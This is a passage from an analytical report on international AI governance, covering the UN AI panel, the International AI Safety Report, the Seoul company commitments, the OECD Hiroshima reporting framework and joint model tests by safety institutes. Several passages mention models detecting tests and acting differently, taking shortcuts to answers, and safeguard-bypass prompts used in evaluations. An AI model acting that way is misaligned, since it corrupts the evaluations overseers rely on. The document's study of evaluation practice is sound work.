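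Bengio defended the panel's choice at the launch. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, and that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Recommendations would also "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence, he said, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). A reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that the UN dialogue has the political mandate, and that scientists can campaign for policies outside the panel.

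His answer treats avoiding policy recommendations and forgoing government approval of the findings as one choice, but a report can do either without the other. The IPCC does not prescribe policy either, and the UN panel's formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", is the IPCC's own. The AI reports also make no recommendations, but unlike the IPCC, they do not ask governments to approve the findings.

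American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 Safety Report, but Bengio confirmed at its release that the United States had declined to endorse the final version. The team still published on schedule. Under IPCC rules, American delegates could have delayed the summary or bargained over its wording until they could accept it. The drawback is that the United States has not accepted any of the report and can ignore it without contradicting itself.

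For a field that changes within months, IPCC-style approval of every summary would probably take too long.

### Praise and decisions

Senior officials have praised both reports. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres told reporters at the UN launch, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, and he urged governments not to wait. The 2026 Safety Report opens with forewords by two ministers. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, whose department published the report, called it an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that it should help policymakers and others to shape national strategies. Neither minister named a strategy or law that the report had changed.

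A session at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 shows how easily praise for a report can be mistaken for use of it. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, joined Bengio to discuss the new edition. She described a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone has notified them. Teo did not credit the report for the law, which Singapore had passed the year before. She explained it as a response to images that target women and children.

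At the same session, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and former White House science official, pointed to a gap between evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would bring the report closer to how officials make decisions, but it would also make the neutrality rule harder to keep, because leaving an option off the list is also a political choice.

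According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Australian government has republished the 2026 edition on its industry department's website and named its nominee and the Australian organisations that contributed. This makes the report easier for Australian officials to find, but it doesn't show that the government has acted on it.

The UN panel relies on the Safety Report more visibly. It cites the 2026 edition on recent technical progress and the misuse of open models, and it adopts one of the report's central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may choose badly if they act before the evidence is in but may act too late if they wait for it. The panel treats this as the main difficulty in governing AI. Still, this use of the report is in another assessment and is not tied to any decision, and Bengio had a leading role in both.

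The AISI letter helped to prompt Burnham's compact. The Safety Report had warned of similar limits to current safety methods nine months earlier, and its findings may well have influenced the letter. But the public account credits the letter, which came from the government's own institute and went directly to the person who had to decide.

A regulator citing a finding as its reason for a rule, a parliamentary committee basing a recommendation on one, or negotiators adopting a report's figures as their common starting point would be clear evidence of the third step on the use scale. The evidence above does not meet that standard for either report, so both belong on the second step. This probably underrates the Safety Report, because officials from about 30 countries have read its drafts since 2024, and some must have used what they learned in unpublished briefings. Bengio's hopes for the 2026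 edition were modest. He expected no treaties from the New Delhi summit and hoped for informal coordination, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

The UN panel has had only five months to attract outside users. Tanner and colleagues describe the Geneva session of the UN dialogue as "informed by" the panel's report, but the dialogue is a sister body, so it does not count as an outside user. The panel's thematic briefs, short reports on subjects such as child safety or AI and the environment, may provide better evidence of use. The panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. If a group of governments asks for a brief because it is drafting a law, the panel will have readers who need a specific question answered, which GPAI's experts seldom had.

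### Two reports with the same chair

Critics can make a fairly strong case that the two reports duplicate each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, are members of the UN panel, as is Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2025. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the same advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Both groups summarise existing research, decline to recommend policies and warn that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Some good scientists now divide their limited time between the two.

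The usual reply is that the reports serve different readers. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The 2026 report has about 150 pages of detail on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and technical safeguards, which suits a regulator or safety institute that already has specialists. The UN report has fewer than 50 pages before the references and is addressed to all 193 member states, many of which have no such institute.

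The UN panel also covers problems that a study of frontier risks would miss. One of its examples concerns Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers. Machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region would learn more from this example than from a chapter on loss of control over advanced AI.

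The division of labour is incomplete, because both reports still cover jobs, human autonomy, cyberattacks and biological misuse. But some overlap is useful, because the UN panel interprets its non-military mandate as excluding military aspects of chemical and biological misuse, while the Safety Report has no such restriction. The United States has distanced itself from both, so American support for either is not assured if the other ends.

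The two reports share a chair and several experts, and one cites the other, so when both give the same warning, the second is weaker confirmation of the first than a minister may assume. The UN panel's 39 members besides Bengio, most of whom had no formal role in the Safety Report, make the two reports more independent, but not fully. Because Bengio chairs both groups, he is also well placed to stop them from duplicating work, and the narrower scope of the 2026 edition suggests that his team has begun to do so.

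### Why the Safety Report outlasted its hosts

The Safety Report kept "safety" in its title when the summits' hosts dropped the word and turned to action and then impact. The most likely reason is that its staff do not work for the host. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a suitable long-term international home for it. Britain continued to do so after the Conservatives, who had commissioned the report, lost power in 2024. In their memo, Velasco and colleagues, who include Bengio and two members of the Mila secretariat, ask for a more durable secretariat for the summits, similar to the one Bengio and the Mila staff already have for the report.

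The authorship rules also helped, because Bengio decided the content and France and India did not have to negotiate it with Britain. They also had little reason to obstruct a report that makes no recommendations and does not commit anyone to anything. The summit host gets a scientific publication to present, largely at someone else's expense, and the writers get a deadline and an audience.

The report survived without the backing of the United States, which withdrew its name, although American academics still helped to write the 2026 edition and American companies still reviewed it. Like the Network's survival, this is evidence that American backing alone does not decide the outcome. However, Britain had the money and the motive to carry on, and a report costs far less than a laboratory network.

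The arrangement depends heavily on one government and one scientist. The British government owned the first two versions and owns the copyright in the 2026 edition. That edition still had a British and Quebec secretariat, a year after Britain described its role as temporary. The 2024 rules give the chair the final say on almost everything but contain no procedure for choosing a successor.

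## Company commitments and public reporting

The summits and the G7 have also asked AI companies directly for promises and for information about what they do, through two voluntary schemes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The G7's scheme is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a form on which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Many companies take part in both, but only the reporting framework has an administrator.

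### What companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced 16 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later. The last additions date from 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

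AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, sets out eight numbered paragraphs. The most concrete promise comes before them. Each company would publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Under the numbered paragraphs, a company also promises to:

- assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training
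- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one

In the extreme case, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards and check that they work. If the safeguards don't work, it has to withhold the model.

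The text leaves companies a lot of room. Each one sets its own thresholds, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies keep their commitments. Companies only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their compliance. This was already a concern in May 2024, because three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let AISI test their models before release had reportedly not yet done so. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The summits also had no secretariat that could have taken on the checking later.

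### Who kept the promises

Private groups checked the companies' compliance instead. The Midas Project, a watchdog, concluded within days of the Paris summit that companies had fallen short, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of companies' frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, it listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

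*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories as failures, including all three Chinese ones. A company without a framework may still do safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. Its reviewers also commended Chinese companies for safety practices that domestic regulation requires.

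Publishing a safety framework is the easiest promise to check, but the framework's quality is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against its own criteria, which are stricter than the Seoul text. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best current practice on every point would score 54%. The main criticism was that the frameworks were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Bengio's November 2025 update to the Safety Report adds that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to the harm they could cause.

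*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposed outside reviews. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had already promised to commission such reviews. By the end of 2025 more companies were testing for severe risks, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers did not consider the external reviews truly independent.

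Companies can differ widely in how well they keep voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on earlier pledges to the Biden administration, giving OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. This may be partly because the public can see a watermark but not a company's internal security.

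### Did the summit cause the frameworks?

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic's first version dates from that month. The earliest frameworks therefore came before the Seoul summit and could not have resulted from it. The summit's text is better understood as a request that other companies adopt what a few were already doing.

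The timing suggests that many companies published frameworks in response to the Paris deadline. Bengio's update counts at least 12 companies with frameworks and dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews* already counted 12 companies in May of that year. Assuming that both counts cover the same companies, at least seven frameworks appeared between January and May 2025. METR's list still had 12 companies in late 2025, so the signatories that had not published by May still had not done so.

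But companies had another reason to write frameworks that spring. The EU was drafting its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and safety frameworks are central to the code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that legislation has made the frameworks more important. So part of what companies promised voluntarily at Seoul now has some legal weight, though legislators could have taken it directly from the companies' policies rather than from Seoul.

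The commitments belong on the third step of the use scale, because a company that writes thresholds into its own policy to meet the Seoul deadline is using the text in a decision. Several companies probably did this, given the timing. The commitments do not reach the fourth step, because companies have no reason to return to the text now that the deadline has passed, and those that operate in Europe have a legal code to follow instead.

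### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment very similar to the strictest one made at Seoul. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

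The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, so on a plain reading Anthropic withdrew part of what it promised there. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

Anthropic has a good defence in the introduction to the Seoul commitments, which allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if they publish their reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so it may evolve too, and Anthropic explained its change publicly. Dropping a promise to pause is also different from building a model that should have triggered a pause. Anthropic therefore probably kept to the letter of the commitments, though it gave up the promise that would matter most in an emergency.

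The new policy goes further on transparency, which the signatories had also promised at Seoul, by providing for published risk reports and external review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, the power to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the sections on risk reports and external review. It is debatable whether this is a fair exchange for the promise to pause, and no one was given the authority at Seoul to decide.

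### From the G7's request to a form

The G7 also started with a voluntary text, its 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which lists 11 actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, G7 ministers then committed in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to finding a way to monitor whether companies applied the code, and asked the OECD for help.

The OECD drew up a questionnaire with advice from a task force of 17 organisations and tested it in the summer of 2024. It launched the framework on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, with a first deadline in mid-April. The fullest outside review is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by Brookings with the Center for Democracy & Technology. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all file reports, are donors to Brookings. The review describes 39 questions under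 seven themes:

1. how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, for example through testing and incident reports
2. how it deals with security vulnerabilities and privacy incidents
3. what it publishes about the capabilities and limits of its systems
4. who inside the organisation is responsible for risk and how they handle incidents
5. how it tells people that they are dealing with AI-generated content
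6. what research on safety and social risks it carries out or funds
7. what it does to spread the benefits of AI

In the first round, companies could answer at any length and choose whether to describe one model or the whole firm. Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30, Google's to 28 and Anthropic's to 10, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). Thirteen of the first 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Two companies' safety tests could easily be hard to compare, because one report might describe a test and the other a policy.

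Bogen and colleagues also found the answers hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some of the large developers answered with links to their own documents, which they can change or delete. Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which organisations could answer with little more than a yes.

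The OECD launched a revised form on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, model developers, application developers and deployers can now concentrate on the questions that fit their role, and several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers. This makes it possible to count practices. For example, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks agents pose, but only eight describe assessing the whole system around the model, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

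The revised form still has one large gap. As *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out, it has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could complete it without naming any risks.

### Which companies report

Thirteen companies had committed to reporting when the framework launched, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 reported in 2025, though Amazon's report did not appear until the end of October. The OECD announced the first 19 reports that spring in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzes 20 of them.

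Organisations submitted 31 reports on the revised form between June and September 2026. Four more had appeared by 19 November, according to the list on the OECD's website. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again and nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not yet.

| Company | Safety framework by late 2025 (Seoul) | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 (to 19 November) |
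|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No, but pledged |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No, but pledged |
| Zhipu | No | No | No |

Three of the strongest developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published frameworks for Seoul and filed Hiroshima reports, which are the most visible requirements of the two schemes. Meta and xAI published frameworks for Seoul but have never filed a Hiroshima report.

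Eligibility rules explain some of the other absences. In the first round, an organisation had to be based in an OECD or GPAI country or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation. This appears to have excluded Chinese developers. It also excluded companies from the United Arab Emirates, such as G42, even though their government belongs to the G7's group of supporters for the Hiroshima process. G42 could therefore publish a framework under the Seoul commitments but could not file a report.

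### Who checks the answers and who uses them

The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports first, and it states that recognition under the scheme is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The only check is therefore that competitors, journalists or former employees can compare a published report with what they know, but the OECD has no procedure for acting on what they find. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies at least state which parts of a report have been independently audited, by whom and with what result.

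A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could use the reports to compare how they handle incidents, and a regulator could use them to see which practices are already common. But Bogen and colleagues found that companies and other observers were unsure who the reports were for. They suggest that governments and large buyers consider giving credit for good reports in procurement, so this is probably not yet routine. About half of their 110 survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. They recruited respondents through professional networks and mailing lists, so awareness among ordinary buyers of AI is probably lower.

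Filling in the form can help a company find gaps in its procedures and settle who is responsible for what. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce executive Paula Goldman argues that common reporting also helps companies deal with differing national rules. That is a supplier's view, and it would be more persuasive coming from a customer who had chosen a product because of a report.

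The form's overlap with European law is also weak evidence that it has a real function. A French nonprofit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compared the revised form with the EU's AI Act and code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those align strongly or partially, or about 46% of all questions. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents this as a saving for companies, which can reuse the evidence they prepared for the EU. But companies would then be using their legal compliance work to fill in the voluntary form. The evidence would be much better if European regulators accepted the form in place of their own paperwork.

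G7 governments are the most obvious users of the form because they asked for it. At Évian in June 2026, their leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that they discussed access to frontier models and threats to national security, and that the leaders agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. A company's own description of its practices cannot provide such evaluations or standards.

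The Hiroshima framework therefore belongs on the second step. Companies file reports and the OECD publishes and analyses them, but there is no clear public case of an outsider basing a purchase, contract or rule on those reports. Filing a report does not count as use, because the company is mostly describing decisions it has already made.

### What the administrator changed

The Seoul commitments therefore rank higher than the Hiroshima scheme, which has permanent staff, a standard form and yearly updates. This is probably because the Seoul commitments required companies to adopt a policy by a deadline, while the Hiroshima form requires only a description. The short Seoul text influenced companies even though nobody was in charge of it.

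Having an administrator made more difference afterwards. The OECD's public list shows who has reported and when, whereas METR had to compile the equivalent list for Seoul. The OECD also collected complaints about the first form and replaced it within 16 months. The British government's page for the Seoul commitments shows one update since 2024, to add signatories. If the Seoul commitments had an administrator, it could have asked the eight late companies for their frameworks, or asked Anthropic how its new policy fitted paragraph IV.

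All 13 of the OECD's first volunteers reported, while only 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories published a framework. This is weak evidence that the OECD secures better compliance, because answering a questionnaire is a much smaller commitment than promising to hold back a product. The OECD's second round of pledges has also gone less well. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to use the revised form, but only 20 had done so by 19 November. The rest still have time, because the OECD first asked for reports by 1 September but now plans to include those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

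### Who deserves the credit

GPAI has the weakest claim to credit for the reporting framework. The G7 requested it four months before the merger, and the OECD's staff would have been working on it even without the merger. GPAI's ministers have since adopted the project, and in February 2026 they listed wider participation in the framework among their priorities, according to the OECD.

The OECD deserves most of the credit for running the scheme because it had staff who could design a form, test it and keep it in use as the G7 presidency passed from Italy to Canada and then to France. The G7 supplied the code of conduct and the request, and its governments also seem to have recruited many of the companies. Japan began the Hiroshima process, and nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 were Japanese, while none were French. In 2026 France held the presidency and hosted the launch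 of the revised form in Paris, and nine of the next 31 reports came from French organisations.

This fits the view that government backing determines how well such schemes do, at least in recruiting companies. But the OECD's form gave companies a specific task once a government had approached them. The next test comes in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency. Most of the largest US developers already report, but Meta and xAI do not.

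## Practical tools and joint model tests

Companies write the Hiroshima reports themselves, while GPAI, the OECD and the Network have made their own technical products, such as definitions, software and test methods. The use of these products is easier to trace than the use of advice, because somebody who copies a definition or acts on a test result usually leaves a record.

### What GPAI's experts delivered

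The expert group reviewed at least 13 projects in GPAI's 2022 report and gave each an entry headed "Impact". It defined impact as what a project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals. Under this definition, a product could count as having an impact even if nobody used it. For example, students collected 140 examples of AI in workplaces, and experts on data rights produced guides, a video and an annotated bibliography. The entry for a project on fair work repeats another project's objectives word for word, which suggests that few people read the report closely before it was published.

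One entry does report that governments had tried a product. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore field-tested the SME portal, a website template for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The portal collects success stories, lets a firm measure how ready it is for AI, and matches it with suppliers that have passed a similar assessment. This comes close to the third step on the use scale, but a field test is not yet a decision to adopt. The entry on privacy technology also mentions "government adoption", but the phrase refers to a partnership with Singapore to support demonstrations that the experts had still to carry out.

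The experts usually looked for users only after settling what the product would be. According to the *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025, reposted by the OECD), they tended to define a problem in 2021, study it in more depth in 2022, and turn to partnerships and practical applications in 2023.

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists 18 projects delivered that year and 25 planned for 2024, 12 of them new. The basic funding from Canada and France did not cover the new ones, so the experts invited member governments to adopt them. The group had also held a workshop in Montreal where experts and officials from 18 countries proposed 44 initiatives. The organisers cancelled its climate change track because too few people were interested, although member governments had named climate change one of their four priorities.

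The 2023 report also describes an unusually direct request from US government representatives. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they asked the experts for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to existing problems. The chair began planning a response in January 2023, and the experts held a "town hall" with governments on 15 May.

It led to answers to members' questions and a plan for a generative AI safety project, which still needed governments' approval at the end of the year.

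The group's chair, Inma Martinez, made the much larger claim in her foreword that some of the experts' work had "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives", but she didn't name any of them.

### A detection rule in European law

The most likely basis for her claim is a proposal from GPAI's project on social media. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* that a developer should have to provide a reliable tool for detecting its model's output before releasing the model to the public, and that anyone should be able to use the tool.

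The proposal puts the duty on developers because they can build detection into the system. One method is to keep a private log of everything the model generates. If a teacher pastes an essay into the detector, it searches the log for a close match, much as plagiarism software searches published texts. Another method is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that software can recognise.

A year later, the project's members wrote in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) that their proposal "had good traction with policymakers in the EU and the US". They credited it, along with "allied efforts", with helping to shape new rules. The drafts of the EU's AI Act allow a partial check of this account.

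| Date | Text | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Users of systems that make deepfakes must disclose this |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Users must label deepfakes; developers of generative models must guard against illegal content and summarise their use of copyrighted training data |
| July 2023 | GPAI report | Developers must provide a public detection tool before release |
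| 1 December 2023 | Draft agreement | The Commission may adopt rules on applying the labelling and detection provisions |
| 2024 | Final Act, Article 50(2) | Providers must mark output in machine-readable form and make it detectable |

Parliament adopted its position before the GPAI report came out, so the published report cannot have influenced that text. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) listed the text's duties on generative models at the time, and they do not include a detection tool. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a working document from the final negotiations, shows the three institutions' versions alongside the draft agreement. The agreement's clause on rules for labelling and detection is in none of those versions. Negotiators therefore added at least this clause after Parliament's vote,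 when the GPAI proposal could have reached them.

The timing is consistent with influence but does not establish it. Other groups were also promoting watermarks and records of content's origin, and several large AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop such tools. The final Act also differs from the proposal, since it does not make a working detector a condition of release and requires reliability only "as far as this is technically feasible". The EU AI Act's *Recital 133*, part of its explanatory preamble, provides some evidence of influence by GPAI's experts. It includes logging among the possible methods, and Knott and his colleagues thought that logging had received too little attention. But they had not invented logging, so negotiators could have found it elsewhere.

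The American evidence is similar. Two of the 2024 paper's co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at a Senate hearing on AI alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and much of the discussion was about labeling and detecting synthetic content. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then asked the Commerce Department to report on ways to do both. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

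Martinez's report dates from November 2023, before the EU's negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so her claim about "directives" was at best premature. The detection proposal may well have helped shape the law, but the drafting record does not show that anyone used it. The proposal therefore stays on the second step of the use scale.

European rules have since moved closer to the proposal. In June 2026 independent experts completed a code of practice on Article 50(2), under which companies would by default offer the public free detection tools. According to Conventus Law, the duty to mark output has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December to comply. Paul Friedl objects in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) that making a detector more widely available makes it easier for malicious users to learn to evade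 it. If he is right, GPAI's experts may have influenced the rules but recommended the wrong form of access.

### The OECD's definition of AI

The OECD's definition of an AI system influenced the same law much more visibly. In 2018 the OECD brought together more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities. Their work led to the definition in the 2019 Recommendation on AI, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

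EU lawmakers needed to define AI because the definition determines which products the AI Act covers. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI as software developed with techniques on a list, including machine learning and statistical methods. In June 2023, Parliament replaced this with a definition based on a "machine-based system". GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers, described the change as alignment with the OECD.

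Parliament adapted the 2019 text, using the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", which the OECD adopted only in its revised definition of November 2023. Either Parliament had seen the OECD's drafts, or each borrowed wording from the other.

The final Act is even closer to the OECD's text. The OECD's revised definition describes a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. The Act uses the same phrase and lists the same examples in the same order, although neither the Commission's draft nor Parliament's had mentioned inference. The OECD's members approved the revision on 8 November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators reached their deal.

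Other lawmakers have used the definition too. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has almost the same sentence as the revised version, and the US Congress had already used most of the 2019 version in a law on AI research.

This is strong evidence for the third step but weaker evidence for the fourth, because a law keeps its definition even if the OECD stops working on AI. Lawmakers would depend on the OECD again only when they needed a revised definition, as the EU did in 2023.

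Support from governments explains part of this success, since 22 of the EU's 27 member states also belonged to the OECD and had approved the wording there. Several of these governments also belonged to GPAI, but its detection report had only the authority of the experts who wrote it.

The OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, published in 2022, has at least one clear outside user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted it for its 2023 guide to managing AI risks. The scheme describes an AI system by its effects on people and the planet, its economic context, its data, its model and its task. NIST's use of it supports Brookings' statement that the scheme underpinned risk management frameworks.

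The incident monitor, which dates from 2023, collects reports of harm from AI by automatically searching news articles. It gives officials a common source of examples, but it is much less useful for measuring how often incidents happen, because its totals depend on what journalists cover. A rise in the totals could mean more incidents or simply more interest in AI.

### Three joint tests

The Network's members have tested models together three times since November 2024.

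| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore led | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and multilingual ability | A trial of joint testing |
| February 2025 | Singapore led; all members except the US took part | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
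| July 2025 | UK, Singapore and Japan led; all members except the US took part | Open and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Lessons about methods, not a ranking of models |

The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes used a language model to judge whether each answer was safe and had people check its judgements, but the people sometimes disagreed with them. An institute that relied only on the model's judgements could therefore report that a safeguard worked in a language where it often failed.

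The third exercise tested agents, which can fail at any of several steps. An agent might refuse to send a customer's data to a stranger, or it might try to send the data and fail because it misused the email program. Both runs end without a leak, but only the first shows that the agent is safe. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says on its page *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the exercise was meant to build better shared ways of testing agents.

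These exercises draw on testers who know many languages and cultures, which no single institute has. They also show that the Network could do technical work without the United States. But the models in the first two exercises were already public, so the results could not affect whether a company released them. The main users of the results were the institutes themselves, which were learning how to test.

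### The best-practice guidance

The Network next tried to turn its experience into advice for others. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), members agreed on general principles, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they left open what evaluators should prioritize when money is short and which results they should keep confidential. Institutes in Singapore, Canada and France, and the EU's AI Office, later wrote separate posts on such questions.

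In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with *Best Practice* (2026), which advises independent evaluators on tests graded by software.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. Under the guidance, the evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It then looks for an existing test and checks that the questions are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data.

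If the test has 200 questions, the evaluator might use four to explore how the model behaves, about 146 to find the best instructions and settings, and the last 50 only for the final score. If the evaluator looked at those 50 earlier, it could keep adjusting the instructions until the model did well on them, and the score would exaggerate the model's ability. The guidance describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The proportions are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large test can use a smaller share for tuning.

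The evaluator then does a small trial run, fixes any errors, runs the full test and keeps complete records. The evaluator should also read some of the model's answers, because models sometimes find a shortcut to the right answer or behave differently when they detect a test.

This advice is sensible but narrow. The document does not cover designing new tests, interpreting results, attempting to break safeguards, or studying whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also refers evaluators of AI agents to other publications. Agents were already the subject of the Network's third joint test, and AISI names them as a priority for its next guidance.

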